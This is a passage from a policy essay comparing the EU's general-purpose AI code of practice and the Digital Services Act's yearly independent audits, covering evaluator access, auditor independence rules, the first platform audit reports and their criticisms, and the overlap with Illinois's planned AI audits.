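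### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

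Signatories have to let qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The company chooses the evaluators and must give them adequate access, time and resources. The company includes their reports in the documents it sends to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The evaluators can't block a release, but the company must take their results into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission can demand information or evaluate the model itself. From August 2026, it can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

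A company can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but companies with the most dangerous models can also use it. The Commission will have to check that a company really searched and didn't just offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

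### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Europe's longest-running requirement for this kind of audit is Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. The act requires all very large platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to their data and to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, but it must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

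The rules on independence are stricter than those for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell it any in the next 12, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Her fee can't depend on the result. Her conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments or negative, and she recommends remedies where needed. The company then has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. It publishes the audit report within three months of receiving it and may remove confidential information, but regulators get the full version.

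Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta's platforms, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X, while Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Several reports contained a negative overall opinion, but a single negative conclusion is enough to cause that, even if the platform met dozens of other obligations.

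Still, it is encouraging that in these opinions, auditors gave bad news to clients who had chosen and paid them, which many of Gujarat's auditors failed to do. One reason may be that the law required them to reach a conclusion on every obligation, so they couldn't hide a failure in a general statement. But reporting a missing field in an advertising database is easier than telling a client that its recommendation system harms teenagers.

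Researchers have criticised the audits on this point. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections, but it doesn't say how much reduction is enough. Auditors therefore relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied, and could confirm that a company had followed its own process without establishing whether it worked. In 2024, before the first reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned that traditional audit firms' standardised methods and tight timelines could crowd out the more ambitious techniques that academics had developed.

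The same could easily happen in Illinois, where auditors will also measure companies against documents the companies wrote. OpenAI may face both kinds of audit at about the same time. Its duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act begin in January 2027, and the first platforms had a year after their duties began to complete an audit. On that schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would be due around January 2028, when Illinois's requirement starts. The European auditor would examine the service the public uses, and the Illinois auditor would check OpenAI's promises about catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it hasn't released.
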